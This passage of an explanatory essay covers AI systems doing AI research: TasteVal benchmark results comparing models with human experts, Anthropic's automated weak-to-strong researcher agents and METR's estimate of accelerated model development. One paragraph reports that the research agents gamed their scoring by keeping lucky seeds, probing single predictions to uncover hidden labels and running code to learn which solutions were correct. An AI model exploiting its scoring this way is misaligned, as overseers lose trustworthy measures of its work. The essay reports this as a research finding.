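| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31 to 1.09 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.22 |
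| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval is above the human baseline. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary a lot between them. Opus 5.5 refused to do one task, but its multiplier is almost the same (2.25) when that task is left out for everyone. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the chip, while an average human run cost $9,123.

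The compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

These trends are compatible because research has diminishing returns. For example, if every doubling of computing time adds 0.12 to a model's score and the model finishes at 1.14 after 40 hours, it would have passed the expert's final score of 1 after about 18 hours, which gives a compute multiplier of 2.2. A modest lead at the end can therefore mean a large saving in time. The compute multiplier is more useful to a company short of chips, but "2.3 times the expert" does not mean that Opus 5.5 found solutions 2.3 times as good.

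### Foresight and noise

In four of the TasteVal tasks, models had to predict an experiment's score from its description and the earlier results in the same run. The best models closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess, which repeated the last score, and the unavoidable error. Jaffe and Sherburn measured error relative to the typical change from one score to the next. The naive guess had an error of 0.61, and they estimated the unavoidable error at 0.21 by repeating 24 experiments nine times each. The best models' error was therefore roughly 0.41.

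The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the trend continues, models will close 90 percent of the gap by October 2030. The compute multiplier has recently grown much faster than the error has fallen, so better foresight probably isn't the only reason models now use computing so well. Persistence seems to be another reason. GPT-5 improved its chosen solution after the first 30 hours of computing in only 21 percent of its runs, compared with 43 percent for Fable 5.1. Older models such as o1 often found one working solution and then just adjusted its settings.

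Predicting results may still have helped. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had ended. It often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results, and listed conditions under which it would stop an experiment early. Its compute multiplier was 1.38 times as high as with ordinary use, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no improvement. It also searched the literature more widely, so any gain may not have come from the predictions.

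Models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts behind the strongest human attempts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training).

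This can be a serious mistake. If a researcher tries 16 changes that do nothing, the best one will appear, on average, to improve the score by 1.77 standard deviations of the noise. A researcher who accepts it will build on an improvement that doesn't exist. A good research world model therefore needs to predict how much a result would vary as well as its typical value. The models did well on TasteVal despite this weakness, but Jaffe and Sherburn had chosen tasks with low-noise scoring. The weakness would probably matter more in reinforcement learning, where results vary more.

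### Hidden scores

In the normal version of TasteVal, the researcher sees a validation score after each submission. Researchers often have no such measure and must invent one, so Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that hid the validation data, the validation scores and how the final score would be calculated.

Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison with human experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see scores as they worked and some might have done worse without them.

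Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the final score poorly. Opus 5.0 seems to have understood the task's purpose better, but it still appears to have lost about half its efficiency because it couldn't see the score. Automatic measurement, one of the properties that work on a computer doesn't always have, thus accounts for a good part of what these systems achieve.

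### No inventions, by models or people

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked how original the solutions were. They had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes:

- Tuned: an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
- Composed: a new combination of existing methods, each used essentially as published.
- Modified: at least one existing method with a change to its structure.
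- Invented: at least one structural part that does not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 was an invention. About 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, including failed ones, contained no inventions either. Most submissions from runs with a compute multiplier above 0.5 were composed, while modified ones were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol.

The human experts invented nothing either, so this result is weak evidence for Zahavy's view that language models can't make the jump to a new idea. Of the experts' submissions, 20 percent were tuned, 72 percent composed and 8 percent modified. Even if experts invented something in one run out of 24 on average, a set of 24 runs would contain no inventions about 36 percent of the time. The test therefore can't show whether people are better at invention, and 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to develop a new method. It does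 show that a researcher can beat strong experts on these tasks without inventing anything.

### How TasteVal could mislead

Jaffe and Sherburn say their tasks may make models look better than they would in a leading laboratory, because scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, every experiment fits on one chip, and the researcher doesn't have to coordinate with anyone. They add that the results could also understate the models' ability, because they made little effort to get the best performance out of the models and spent about 30 times as much on each human run as on each model run.

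The growth rate is uncertain for other reasons too. If models are improving more slowly at choosing problems, it overstates their progress in research taste as a whole. Growth could also slow down if further progress requires new ideas instead of better combinations of old ones. But it could speed up if AI companies train models specifically for experimental taste, which they may not be doing yet. Jaffe and Sherburn also think models are probably improving faster at using many chips in parallel than at using one chip at a time, which is all TasteVal gives each researcher.

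These uncertainties greatly affect forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate for research taste into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress. The probability that improvements in taste would be enough to keep AI progress accelerating rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that taste grows as fast in frontier research as on their eight small tasks, and that the ability to choose problems keeps pace.

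### Anthropic's weak-to-strong researchers

Agents have also worked on a problem that human researchers had already tried to solve, which is how to train a strong model using a weaker one. Researchers study this as a small version of a problem people may one day face, supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model labels the training examples, often wrongly, and the aim is to train the strong model to do better than the weak one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to a team of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents at Anthropic.

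They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" and "teacher" are the two models' scores, and the ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. For example, if the teacher scored 60 percent and the ceiling were 80 percent, a student scoring 70 percent would have a PGR of 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model use.

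The agents found much better methods, but the comparison wasn't equal. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours. They also adapted methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to develop new ones.

Each agent had an isolated workspace, code for training and running models, and working versions of the human researchers' methods. The agents could share findings on a forum and exchange code. They did not have the correct labels, but they could submit predictions for a PGR score as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own predictions, and their final score was lower. People therefore supplied the problem, the measure of success, and some of the variety in the ideas.

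One of the agents' methods estimates how far to trust each of the teacher's labels. For a true answer *y* and a label *w* from the teacher, it uses Bayes' rule:

*P*(*y* | *w*) ∝ *P*(*w* | *y*) *P*(*y*)

The method uses the student's predictions before training as *P*(*y*). Suppose the student gives answer A a 60 percent chance of being better, the teacher chooses B, and the teacher is right 70 percent of the time on similar examples. The weights are 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for A and 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for B, so B now has a 0.28 / 0.46 = 61 percent chance. The method trains the student on these probabilities, uses the improved student to re-estimate the teacher's reliability, and repeats. It reached a PGR of 0.78.

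The agents seem to have succeeded by testing ideas quickly and dropping the bad ones, rather than by knowing in advance which would work. They developed their ideas as they went, and each training run took less than two hours. In informal trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began. This worked much worse than developing ideas along the way, partly because many ideas that sounded well founded failed in practice.

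The agents also exploited the scoring system in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some tried many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score highest and used it to train the next one. Others changed a single prediction and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. On a programming task, where the student was supposed to learn from the teacher which solutions were correct, agents ran the solutions to find out. Wen and colleagues concluded that methods found by agents need testing on entirely new data.

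Two of the methods were also tried on mathematics and programming, with only their settings changed. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker there.

Wen and colleagues then tried the method based on Bayes' rule at a larger scale, with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Sonnet 4's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that they didn't ask for those preferences in the best way, so the method may still be useful.

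### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated whether heavy use of agents was helping Anthropic improve its models much faster. Such a speed-up would be evidence that agents are good at more than small, artificial tasks. From August to October 2026, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

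METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4.

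METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the present acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life" that this might come soon.

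Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Her reasoning starts from the fact that models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms normally provide a fraction *a* of progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, then doubling total progress requires algorithms to improve faster by a factor of

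1 + 1 / *a*

This is 3 if *a* is one half and 2.5 if *a* is two thirds, which matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that progress grows with the square root of each, so labour alone would have to increase by a factor of 4 to 9. Improvements also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

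The result of this calculation depends heavily on the square root. If experimental computing were a strict limit, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's models, no amount of extra labour would have doubled the pace. So if METR is right, either labour can replace experimental computing better than that model allows, or AI has helped Anthropic get more out of each experiment, which is what TasteVal measures. The two explanations have different implications for how long the acceleration can last, and the published figures don't show which is correct.

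METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions, which Anthropic said were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", covered important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take this finding largely on trust.

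### Whether a body was ever in question

These results could mean that AI research doesn't require a body. Opus 5.5 has never handled an object, yet it used computing more efficiently than the best of several human experts. This counts against the view that the reasoning needed for research can develop only through physical experience. It is compatible with Farmer's view that the models' concepts originally came from people with bodies.

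The other reading is that nobody should have expected a body to matter for these tasks. Choosing training text and correcting a teacher's labels involve no physical objects. Some TasteVal tasks use images, but even there the researcher proposes changes to a training recipe and reads a score. LeCun and Zahavy had both made exceptions for work with symbols before these results appeared. Neither had predicted that lacking a body would stop a language model from choosing training text, so its success doesn't refute them.

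The second reading better describes what the experiments tested. The experiments provide no evidence about robot learning or repairing faulty chips. METR's estimate is especially weak evidence about whether AI research requires a body, because people still work alongside the AI at Anthropic and could be supplying whatever it lacks.

But if the second reading is right, it also supports the argument for automating AI research. A critic who says these tasks never required a body has accepted that a substantial part of the field can be automated without one. The remaining disagreement is about how much of AI research resembles these tasks.

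The systems' shortcomings had little to do with a lack of physical experience. People learn to check for noise, for example, from statistics. Invention is the only area where having a body might still matter, and testing that would require a task on which human experts invent something.
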